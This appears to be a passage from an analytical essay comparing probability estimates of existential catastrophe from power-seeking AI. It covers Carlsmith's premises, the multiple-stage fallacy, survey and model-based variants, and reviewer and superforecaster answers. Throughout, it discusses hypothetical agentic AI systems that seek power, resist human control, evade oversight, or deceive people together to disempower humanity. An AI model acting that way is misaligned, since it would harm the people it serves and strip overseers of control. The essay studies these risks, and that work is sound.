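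If Carlsmith had written 25%, the shorter version would have given 5.7%, and the extra cases would have had a probability of about 0.55%. He gives all his probabilities in steps of five points, and one such step is enough to turn an impossible answer into a reasonable one. The two versions agree as well as anyone could expect of rough numbers, but they are too rough to find the probability of the extra cases by subtracting one total from the other.

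### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main objection to estimates like Carlsmith's is that they commit what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is to list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a moderate probability, and multiply until the outcome looks very unlikely. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page that explains the idea, uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

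Yudkowsky identified three faults in this kind of reasoning, and Kaufman (2016) quotes them in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Carlsmith warns of the same three: people revise the later probabilities too little, overlook routes to the outcome, and prefer middling numbers. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method.

Soares thought the third fault might apply to Carlsmith's estimate. A person who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two. Soares worried that the 5% came mostly from the number of steps.

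If so, Carlsmith's three-premise total should have been several times higher than his six-premise total, but it is slightly lower. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he tried to keep the versions consistent and says he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Soares made both kinds of estimate himself and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the gap as a sign that he, too, had not raised his later probabilities enough. None of the gap came from premise 2, on incentives, because he had put it at 100%.

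Carlsmith also restated the argument positively, as a list of ways for humanity to avoid the catastrophe, and got about 95%. Soares answered that this can't correct the bias. Any one item on the list is enough for survival, so moderate probabilities push the chance of survival up, towards 63 in 64 for a list of six. He thought a real test would make survival depend on several things at once. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would put survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive without all three, and Soares's example leaves out every route to survival on which one of the conditions fails. Critics make the same objection to Carlsmith's own multiplied probabilities.

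### Carlsmith's defence of the method

Carlsmith accepts that all three faults can occur, but he thinks a short argument can also mislead by obscuring how many separate things have to go wrong. In his replies to Soares, he says that some claims are conjunctive. For example, if someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should consider each part. A good breakdown divides an argument into as many parts as it really has, and makes any common cause of several parts a separate premise.

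Others defended the method from experience. Kaufman noted that businesses routinely estimate what fraction of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021), a reader with forecasting experience wrote that good forecasters often break questions down this way because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. But the longest chain he could remember using had four steps, and the questions were about geopolitics, where forecasters find out fairly soon whether they were right.

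Soares's point about common causes has more force against some premises than others. He argued that if the first few steps of a surprising story come true, they probably share a cause, and the later steps should become very likely. Carlsmith agreed in principle, but he saw little connection between how hard alignment is, when advanced AI arrives and how well society responds. He was, however, considering a higher probability for premise 5, because a world in which AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage might be close to losing control altogether. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 60% would bring the total to 7.7%, which is higher than it would be if premise 2 were certain.

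Yudkowsky nevertheless singled out premise 2 in August 2025, in the comments on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025). He cited Carlsmith's estimate as an example of the fallacy and complained that it gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another commenter objected that premise 2 doesn't claim this, and put the actual premise at about 90%. Using 90% would raise Carlsmith's total to 5.8%. Even if Yudkowsky were right that 80% was foolish, correcting it would leave Carlsmith's total far below Soares's.

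Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe. His examples include people deploying a dangerous system by accident, even though nobody found it attractive, and systems that seek power without quite meeting his definition of APS. But the figure is a lower bound only if his six probabilities are right, and they may be too high. Rohin Shah also described the 5% as a lower bound in the Alignment Newsletter, but when he put his own numbers into the same argument he got 3%, and later about 4%.

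Carlsmith thought that when catastrophe came by an overlooked route, the false premise would most likely be 2 or 3. He didn't think such routes made up more than about half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they made up half, his total would double to 10.3%. Futures with weak incentives could hardly account for that increase by themselves. They make up 13% of all futures, so the chance of catastrophe in them would have to be about 40%, four times as high as in futures with strong incentives. Futures in which incentives are strong but premise 3 is false make up 31%, and would need a risk of about 16%. If overlooked routes make Carlsmith's product much too low, the more likely reason is that people could lose control of APS systems even if aligning them is not especially hard.

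## Other models of the same risk

Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability, so he arrived at a single overall probability. Some later models keep his premises but assign each a range of probabilities. Others use different premises, none of which separately covers whether agentic systems will be built, so readers have to work out which premises reflect doubt about that.

### A spread around each premise

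*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in the modelling software Analytica. A user sets a probability for each of the six premises, and the model multiplies them. Agency appears in the first two premises, as it does in Carlsmith's report. The user can also load the answers of researchers who reviewed that report. Their median total is 9.15%, though a few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided the question.

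The reviewers disagreed so much that their median is not very informative on its own. The model fits a probability distribution to their answers for each premise, draws a value from each distribution, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many times. Half of the products are below 1%, and about a tenth are above 15%.

The same method can put a spread around one person's numbers. Carlsmith's probabilities give a total of 5% with no spread. As the spread widens, the median total falls to about 0.75%, but the mean barely moves, so the lower median doesn't mean that being less sure about AI makes catastrophe less likely.

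### Why the mean and the median come apart

Let A again be the agency premise and B the claim that agentic systems would cause a catastrophe if people built them. Suppose that half of a group of forecasters give A a probability of 90% and the other half give it 10%, with the same split on B. If we pick an answer for each premise at random and multiply the two, four results are equally likely: 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%.

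The mean of these is 25%, the same as multiplying the two average answers (50% × 50%), but the median is only 9%. Because no probability exceeds 100%, each product can't be higher than the lower of its two answers. Most products are therefore low, and a few high ones raise the mean.

Someone who has no idea which of the four totals to believe should use the mean. Out of 400 futures, 100 for each total, we would expect 81 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 100 catastrophes, or 25%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reaches the same conclusion and calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion. It also points out that the effect reverses if the steps are needed for survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if it solves two problems, and forecasters again give each either a 90% or a 10% chance of being solved. The median risk is then 91%, above the mean of 75%.

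The median can still be the right figure for a different question. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used random draws of this kind in 2018 to study the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no other civilisations although many estimates suggest there should be many. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy had ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of an empty galaxy. They wanted the probability that the number of civilisations is below one, and a wider spread does raise that probability.

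### Bates's low-risk worlds

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies the Fermi method to Carlsmith's premises. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Each question after the first assumed that the earlier claims were true.

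| Claim, assuming people invent AGI | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI systems and use them | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
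| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** |

Bates then picked one answer to each question at random, usually from several different people, and multiplied the six answers together. He did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. His headline figure of 1.6% is their geometric mean, which gives very low values much more influence than an ordinary average does.

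Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but his survey doesn't fully support this. A total of 0.5% in his simulation is the product of six answers, perhaps from six people. It doesn't describe a kind of world that has a 50% chance of being ours, and Bates admits that his result depends on how well his respondents' views represent reality. His practical advice still holds. If the risk could be either tiny or enormous, it makes sense to fund research to find out which, and to have a plan for each case, even though 18.7% is a better guide than 1.6% to how respondents would bet.

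### Does agency drive the result?

The agency premise has almost nothing to do with Bates's low totals. His first question asks about incentives to build AGI, whereas Carlsmith asked about systems that plan and understand power. A respondent could answer 99% while expecting AGI to be a very good tool that does not plan. This probably explains much of the gap between Bates's 97.2% and Carlsmith's 80%. Respondents could express doubt about agency only in their answers to later questions, if at all.

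If every respondent had been certain about incentives, the product of the averages would have risen only from 18.7% to 19.2%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers, but at most one of the 42 answers could have been close to zero, because they fall short of 100% by 2.8 points on average, or about 118 points altogether. Even if one respondent had answered 1%, changing all 42 answers to 100% would raise the geometric mean from 1.6% to no more than about 1.8%.

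Bates's comparison supports the same conclusion. He compared the answers behind simulations with a total risk below 3% to those behind simulations with a total above 35%. The answers about incentives were distributed almost identically in both groups, while those about alignment and disempowerment differed more. He thinks research on whether people could contain a misbehaving AI would help most to determine whether we are in a low-risk or high-risk world.

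Bates's assumption of independence matters more. He draws each answer separately, which assumes that a person's view of one premise is unrelated to their view of the next. The table shows how the two-premise example changes if that assumption is wrong.

| How the forecasters' answers go together | Possible totals | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | 81%, 9%, 9%, 1% | 25% | 9% | 9% |
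| Those who say 90% to A also say 90% to B | 81% or 1% | 41% | 41% (midpoint) | 9% |
| Those who say 90% to A say 10% to B | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The mean follows a rule that *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses to explain the effect:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when high values of *x* tend to go with high values of *y*. The Analytica model sets it to zero, with the caveat that it probably isn't zero in reality.

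Bates calls his method "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated. That is true of his claim that half the totals are below 3%. The 1.6% is less sensitive to correlation than he suggests, because the average of the logarithms is the same however we pair the answers. But the 1.6% is a geometric mean, so it shouldn't be used as the probability of catastrophe.

His data show a hint of positive correlation. When he asked respondents directly for the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, their average was 23.2%, higher than the product, 18.7%. We would expect this if people who worried about one step also worried about the others. But respondents may instead have been thinking of routes that the six questions leave out, or have found the multiplication hard to do in their heads.

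### Making agency depend on something else

The Analytica model is part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, which aims to compare several detailed models of AI catastrophe, some of them incompatible with each other, by treating them as competing experts. Bates expected the project to produce better numbers than his survey did.

The model is an influence diagram, in which each variable is a node with arrows to the variables it affects. The user still enters the probability of strong incentives directly, but the format allows a modeller to add a variable that influences agency, such as how much valuable work requires planning, and let it affect several premises at once.

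To see what this would change, suppose there is a 50% chance that most valuable work requires planning. If it does, the chance of strong incentives to build APS systems is 95%, and such systems would go on to cause a catastrophe 15% of the time, because everyone is in a hurry to use them. If it doesn't, the figures are 65% and 5%. The average chance of strong incentives is then 80%, as in Carlsmith's estimate. With his 65% for feasibility, the total is

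0.65 × (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.05) = 5.7%.

A forecaster who multiplied the averages instead would get 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 5.2%. Her mistake is to use 10% for the danger. If incentives are strong, the work is more likely to require planning, and the danger rises to 10.9%. The diagram includes this correction, which adds only half a percentage point in this example, even though the upstream node strongly affects both premises.

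Other changes to the model could make the premise about agency less explicit. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests a shorter version that replaces the first two premises with an estimate of when people will develop AGI. Like Carlsmith's three-premise version, it has no separate step for incentives, and it suits only someone who thinks any AGI will be an agent. By contrast, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* includes a table that lists as a separate precondition that some AI systems will pursue goals consistently over long periods.

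Someone who had run a workshop on the model reported a related worry in the comments on the Analytica article. Participants thought much depended on the definition of an APS system, since a sceptic can accept that AGI is coming and still doubt that anyone will build a system that fits the definition. They also thought existing forecasts of AGI couldn't easily be turned into forecasts of APS systems. A system with human-level skill at every task that takes less than a minute of thought might count as AGI on some definitions and still have very little ability to plan. Another comment suggested taking the first two probabilities from the Direct Approach, a method for estimating when AI could imitate the writing of a human expert. That method, like the forecasts Carlsmith cited, covers only capability.

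The model also lets users give some weight to "outside views" that don't rely on the premises, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true, or what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species appeared. The workshop's participants recommended giving these views as much weight as Carlsmith's premises. If the model took a simple average of the two estimates, any change to the incentives premise would have half its usual effect on the total.

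### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replaces Carlsmith's premises with two others. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The argument fails if either premise is false, and the paper describes four ways one could be. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful systems exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some systems have goals that give them a reason to, but people reliably detect those systems and switch them off.

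Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of four probabilities of failure, each of which assumes that the earlier stories have failed. The paper works out what several imaginary forecasters would conclude, rather than settling on one set of numbers.

| Chance that each story succeeds | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
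|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For a forecaster who gives each of the four survival stories a 5% to 25% chance, Cappelen and colleagues report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be about 32% (0.75⁴). They conclude only that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who thinks a plateau of either kind has at most an 80% chance of preventing catastrophe must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance to put the risk below 5%.

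These totals aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover a few thousand years, which gives small risks much longer to add up, whereas his stop at 2070. "Destroyed" here includes a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but AI systems could take political control without destroying humanity in this sense if they left people free in their private lives.

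The paper's main argument has no premise about agency, but its case against the alignment story depends on one. In that story, we survive because powerful systems lack the goal of destroying us, even as a means to something else, whether or not they share our values. The paper gives several reasons for doubting that powerful systems will lack this goal. Companies want AI workers that pursue the company's success over long periods, against competitors who want the opposite. Systems with goals need scarce resources, may resist human control, and have a reason to gain power whatever their goals are. If an AI wanted nothing from us and left for space, the laboratories would build another one that they could exploit.

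All of these reasons assume systems that pursue goals. A weakly agentic system with no goals doesn't have the goal of destroying humanity, so a reader who doubts that agentic systems will be built should give the alignment story a higher probability. She could also give the technical plateau a higher probability, since some defenders of that story argue that larger language models won't learn to plan.

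The moderate optimist, who gives the alignment story a 50% chance, might see a 20% chance that powerful systems will be weakly agentic, in which case they won't destroy anyone. If they are agentic, she might give the alignment story a 37.5% chance. Together these make 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 50%. If she became certain that the systems would be agentic, her total would rise by a quarter, from 6.25% to 7.8%. Carlsmith's total rises by the same proportion if his incentives premise becomes certain. She therefore has as much doubt about agency as he does, but it isn't visible in her four numbers.

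But it is too optimistic to treat weakly agentic systems as harmless. Cappelen and colleagues count a system as extremely powerful if a terrorist group could use it to destroy humanity. Such a system might have no goals of its own to restrain it, and the paper's oversight story is about catching systems that have the goal of destroying us, so the system could get past both safeguards. A 10% chance of this in the moderate optimist's weakly agentic futures would add half a percentage point to her total.

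### A tree with two routes to catastrophe

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised in 2026) uses four probabilities, but arranges them differently. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives, which the paper defines as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people. If it arrives, p₂ is the chance that it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer intervene. If it takes over, p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start. If they aren't, p₄ is the chance that it fails to correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. The result is

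p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The paper knows of no survey that asks experts for these four numbers, so it makes up combinations that roughly match the totals of well-known people. These range from 0.01% to 95%, and the inputs are illustrations, not the views of the people concerned. Quite different combinations can give similar totals:

| AI arrives | AI takes over | Misaligned from the start | Can't correct itself later | Total |
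|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Four probabilities of 50% give a 19% chance of catastrophe in the economists' tree and 6.25% in *AI Survival Stories*, because the two models use the fourth probability differently. *AI Survival Stories* treats oversight as one more chance to survive after alignment has failed. In the economists' tree, an AI that is aligned at first can still go wrong later, so the fourth probability adds another route to catastrophe. Moderate answers to the same number of questions therefore don't always lower the estimate by the same amount, which limits how far the multiple-stage fallacy can explain low estimates.

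The tree has no branch for agency, because the paper predicts that transformative AI will be "highly agentic" once it exists. A reader who isn't sure could lower p₁, on the grounds that AI of this kind may never arrive, or lower p₂, on the grounds that a powerful tool wouldn't take over. Lowering either by a fifth lowers the total by a fifth. But p₂ also covers takeovers in which people voluntarily hand over their decisions to cut costs or keep up with competitors. Those might happen with systems that don't pursue goals, so a reader who doubts agency should reduce p₂ less than if every takeover were a seizure of power.

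The paper sets the existential risk from AI to zero on the branches where transformative AI doesn't arrive or doesn't take over. It also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, and says the full risk must be higher for that reason.

Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying the same set of probabilities for every kind of AI catastrophe, because a condition that matters in one case may be irrelevant in another. Their conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous system include autonomy and strategic competence, but organisational failures may depend more on who deployed what, and why. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly records whether each type of risk comes from humans, AI or both, and assigns chemical, biological and nuclear risks to humans. Neither paper gives probabilities. If someone added them, a reader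 who completely rejected the agency premise would assign zero only to the catastrophes that require an autonomous planner, whereas in Carlsmith's model her whole estimate would be zero.

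## What reviewers and superforecasters said about the premise

Two groups have given probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, including premise 2, which concerns incentives. Open Philanthropy, his employer, invited researchers to review a draft of his report. It later hired the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect the views of superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. Both groups filled in nearly the same questionnaire.

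Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* has a section for each stage of the argument. The section on incentives summarises Carlsmith's three reasons for expecting APS systems, then asks whether they are persuasive and how probable premise 2 is. A question at the end asks for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe in which all six premises are true. Reviewers could multiply their earlier answers to get this, but they didn't have to.

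### The invited reviewers

Twelve of the reviews are public. An academic economist wrote another but declined to publish it. The table gives the reviewers' answers on incentives, on two of the later premises and on the total.

| Reviewer | Strong incentives (2) | Alignment is difficult (3) | Humanity is disempowered (5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | no answer | 95% | no answer | over 77% |
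| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 90% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 50% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 80% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 80% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 50% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
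| Anonymous computer scientist | 50% | no answer | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 80% | 40% | 40% | 5% |

Soares reached his total with Carlsmith's three-premise version, which has no step for incentives. The other eleven gave the incentives premise probabilities between 20% and 90%, with a median of 80%, the same as Carlsmith's own estimate. The totals vary far more, from about one in five million to more than three in four, with a median of 2.75%.

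For most of the reviewers, becoming certain of the incentives premise would make little difference. Lifland's total would go from 30% to 33%, and Garfinkel's from 0.4% to 0.5%. Nanda's would double, from 9% to 18%, because he had put the premise at only 50%. Thorstad doubted the premise most, and his total would rise fivefold, but only from one in five million to one in a million, because his other answers had already made the risk negligible.

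Lifland and Garfinkel nearly agree about incentives, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of about 74. Their answers on incentives contribute a factor of 1.1 to that gap, which is less than 3% of it on a log scale. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 5, disempowerment 2.7, feasibility 2.2, high-impact failures 1.8 and the last premise 1.3. Garfinkel thought his most important disagreement with Carlsmith was over premise 3, alignment difficulty.

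The group as a whole also disagreed less about incentives than about alignment difficulty. Thorstad gave the lowest answer on both, so it is fairer to leave him out. Without him, the highest answer on incentives is 1.8 times the lowest, while the highest answer on alignment difficulty is more than five times the lowest. People even disagreed more about whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070 than about incentives. Wallace put the probability of feasibility at 10%, and the anonymous computer scientist put it at more than 99%.

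Kokotajlo is the clearest case of a reviewer whose overall estimate doesn't match the product of his premises. His six answers multiply to about 44%, but he put the chance of catastrophe at 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought people should give some weight to the views of those more pessimistic than themselves. Raising his 90% for the incentives premise to 100% would bring the product only to 48%, so that premise can't account for the 21-point gap. Garfinkel, by contrast, reported the 0.4% that his answers implied. He wrote afterwards that he was a little surprised by how small it was and would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent.

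### What the reviewers meant by planning

Garfinkel's 80% for incentives matches Carlsmith's exactly, but the two men were not thinking of quite the same claim.

Garfinkel sees planning as a way to improve a system's policy, which is the rule that turns its inputs into actions. A Go program can improve its policy by playing more games or by simulating games it hasn't played, and Garfinkel calls the simulation planning. He doesn't think planning is inherently more useful than learning, because a learner with enough experience could do anything a planner can. Planning is much more practical, though, because in many fields nobody could give a system enough real experience to make simulation unnecessary. He therefore found the argument from available techniques the most convincing of Carlsmith's three. Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness.

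Carlsmith replied that he cares about how a system decides what to do in a particular case, whether or not its general policy changes. He gave the example of a system that has to build a working car on a new planet, from unfamiliar materials and within a set time. He found it very hard to see how anything could do this without predicting the results of its actions and choosing between them.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith would classify some machines differently. AlphaGo normally searches through possible continuations before it moves. Without the search, its neural network picks a move from the position on the board, and Garfinkel would say that it no longer plans, since giving it more time wouldn't improve the move. Carlsmith thinks a fixed network could in principle run something like simulations internally and choose on that basis, and he would count that as planning. Garfinkel later allowed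 that this was conceivable on a loose definition, but only for a network with a huge number of layers. His stricter definition would move some of Carlsmith's catastrophes to the remainder, as would a definition that leaves out assemblies of tools.

Garfinkel also said that if planning can emerge in a system that nobody designed to plan, we should find models that do dramatically better when they have more time to think.

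The two also differ about why planning would be dangerous. Carlsmith thinks it would be dangerous because a planner can notice that power would help it. Garfinkel points out that a system that learns only by trial and error would have to make many visible, incompetent attempts at murder before it became good at it, and someone would stop it. A planner could instead make its mistakes in a simulation that its developers can't read. On this account, planning is most dangerous when people can't see it happening, so a reader who accepts that agentic systems are coming might still give premise 3 a lower probability if she expects developers to be able to inspect the systems' plans.

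### Objectives, networks and strategic awareness

Garfinkel also criticizes the word "objectives", which he thinks makes readers imagine something single-minded. By Carlsmith's definition, a couch potato who considers going to the gym and decides to stay in is a strategically aware planner. Nobody would describe his life as a fragile balance of powerful drives, and slightly changing one of his preferences wouldn't turn him into a conqueror. Garfinkel says that if we describe an AI like the couch potato in terms of its objectives, making it safe sounds like strapping thousands of rockets to an object without letting it move.

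Carlsmith agreed that a couch potato is an APS-style planner. But he noted that a couch potato would probably do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, which suggests that one would seek power if it took little enough effort. Developers will also want systems much better than people at science or strategy, and it is less obvious that such systems could be as harmless, though Carlsmith conceded that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes. Like Grace's Walmart AI, couch-potato systems would count against the later premises but not against premise 2.

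Garfinkel would also have preferred a narrower definition that excludes loose networks of thousands of separate models. No single person does engineering, though people think of it as a task that one AI might take over. Thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station, using many pieces of software. If AI work is distributed in the same way, comparisons with human institutions may be more helpful than comparisons with human minds or human evolution, and the danger may come more from how people connect the models than from how they train each one. Garfinkel was more optimistic about such a future, partly because keeping humans in the loop seems more promising there.

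Carlsmith agreed with much of this. He observed that Google is an agent in some sense, but that treating it as a very big human would often lead to wrong predictions about its behaviour. He still didn't want to exclude networks from the definition, because readers might then conclude that a modular future has none of the problems he describes.

Lifland also wanted more clarity about what strategic awareness is. Thorstad asked how much of the world a system's models must cover for the system to qualify as strategically aware, and he wanted a clearer account of agentic planning. His 20% for incentives may partly reflect a demanding reading of these terms, but he gave alignment difficulty 0.1% because he thought Carlsmith had not offered enough positive argument for instrumental convergence. He was still making that case in 2026, when he argued that none of the leading defences of instrumental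 convergence supports a version strong enough for the argument from power-seeking.

Soares doubts that strategic awareness matters much. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he expects the AI systems likely to kill us to have it. But if people manage to use AI to end the period of acute danger, he thinks the odds are about even that the systems they use will have it. Carlsmith sees no real conflict. He included strategic awareness because a system needs it to recognise the value of power, and a system that saves us may not need to recognise that.

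Soares also suspected that Carlsmith's idea of a powerful AI that isn't an agentic planner was a system that deeply defers to humans. Soares had little hope that anyone could build one in time. Carlsmith answered that he didn't mean deference, because a perfect butler makes plans and understands his situation, and so would be an APS system. When he imagines a future without APS systems, he thinks of AI whose planning is so brittle or so limited to one domain that it doesn't respond to opportunities for power. He calls this "sphexish", after the Sphex wasp, whose routines look planned but are rigid. Expecting AI to be obedient is therefore a good reason to lower an estimate for premise 3, but not for premise 2.

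Lifland's main criticism was about the form of the whole argument. He would prefer to think about AI the way players think about a strategy board game, where they try to reach a position from which they are confident of winning. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask how likely some particular system is to disempower humanity, but Lifland thought they should ask how likely we are to reach a state in which nobody will deploy such a system. With many developers, that state could be hard to reach, and very high probabilities for the later premises might be reasonable. Carlsmith agreed that reaching that state is necessary, but he thought a full account of winning would bring in too much else, such as deliberate misuse and risks that don't involve AI. Lifland also thought the six premises miss some catastrophes, and he put the chance of any catastrophe through AI at 35% to 40%, compared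 with 30% for Carlsmith's route.

### The superforecasters' first answers

Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 for the Good Judgment project. In the first phase, 21 superforecasters read Carlsmith's report and wrote separate reviews between August and October 2022. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. The superforecasters answered the same questions as the invited reviewers, plus one about the multiple-stage fallacy.

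Their median estimate for the incentives premise was 85%, slightly higher than Carlsmith's. Nine of the 21 gave 90% or more, and only four gave 50% or less. The experts were a little more confident than the non-experts, with medians of 89.5% and 82%. Even so, the median estimate for the overall probability of catastrophe was only 0.3%.

Two of the experts were certain that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems. One of them was also certain that alignment would be difficult, but put the chance that power-seeking AI would then do a trillion dollars of damage at one in 100,000, so their overall estimate of catastrophe was 0.000002%. The other put the chance of disempowerment at zero. An expert who put the chance of strong incentives at only 60% had one of the highest overall estimates, 7.7%.

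More generally, the superforecasters who were surest about incentives tended to give lower totals. The nine who answered 90% or more had a median total of 0.1%. For the eight who answered less than 80%, the median was between 0.2% and 0.5% (two of them gave only an upper limit). With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that believing in agents makes people less worried. But if doubt about agency were the main reason for low estimates, we would expect the surest group to have the higher median.

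### The final forecast

Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where these and other superforecasters could challenge each other and change their answers. A last round followed in May 2023, and the final figures are the medians of everyone's most recent forecasts.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Invited reviewers | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
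| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking does great damage | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. It disempowers humanity | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Total as stated | 5% | 2.75% | 0.3% | 1% |
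| Product of the six answers above | 5.1% | 8.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

All the columns except Carlsmith's contain medians, and the medians for the invited reviewers leave Soares out of premises 3 to 6.

The last two rows don't match because the median of a set of products can be quite different from the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions. One says 90% and 10%, another says 10% and 90%, and the last says 10% to both. The median answer to each question is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives totals of 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. The invited reviewers' mismatch went the other way. Most of them gave a low answer to at least one premise, though not all to the same one, so their median total is lower than the product of their medians. That product is close to the 9.15% that *A Model-based Approach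 to AI Existential Risk* reports as their median total, which may have been calculated in a similar way.

Some superforecasters also gave totals much higher than the product of their own probabilities. One expert's six probabilities multiply to about 0.4%, but the expert gave a total of 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, but that expert gave 5%. They may have thought that Carlsmith's premises miss a lot of the risk or that multiplying makes the answer too low, or they may have made mistakes.

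It is difficult to say whether the superforecasters became more worried between the two rounds, because their median total rose from 0.3% to 1% while the product of their medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. But they clearly became more confident in each of the first three premises and less confident in each of the last three.

### Disagreement about agency and about what comes after

The superforecasters' final answers are more pessimistic than Carlsmith's for the first half of the argument. Their answers to premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42% and his to 21%, so they thought it twice as likely that people will be able to build agentic systems, will have strong reasons to, and will find it hard to make safe ones. They were much less pessimistic about premises 4 to 6, where his answers multiply to 25%, nearly fifty times their 0.5%.

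If the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's 80% for incentives, their product would fall only slightly, from 0.21% to 0.19%. If they kept their own first three answers and adopted his last three, it would rise to 10.3%, twice his 5.1%. They disagree with him most on premise 5. Replacing his 40% with their 5% on that premise alone would lower his product to 0.6%.

The invited reviewers' comments suggest how someone can accept that agents are coming and still reject the later steps. One argued that we already live with powerful agents whose aims differ from ours. Amazon, for example, is not very aligned with what humanity as a whole wants, but society more or less keeps it in check. Aschenbrenner thought that people could probably correct misbehaving AI because power would be spread among many parties and other new technology would help. His exceptions were AI that improved explosively fast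 and many systems deceiving us together over a long period. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and raised the possibility that AI systems gain power because people give it to them.

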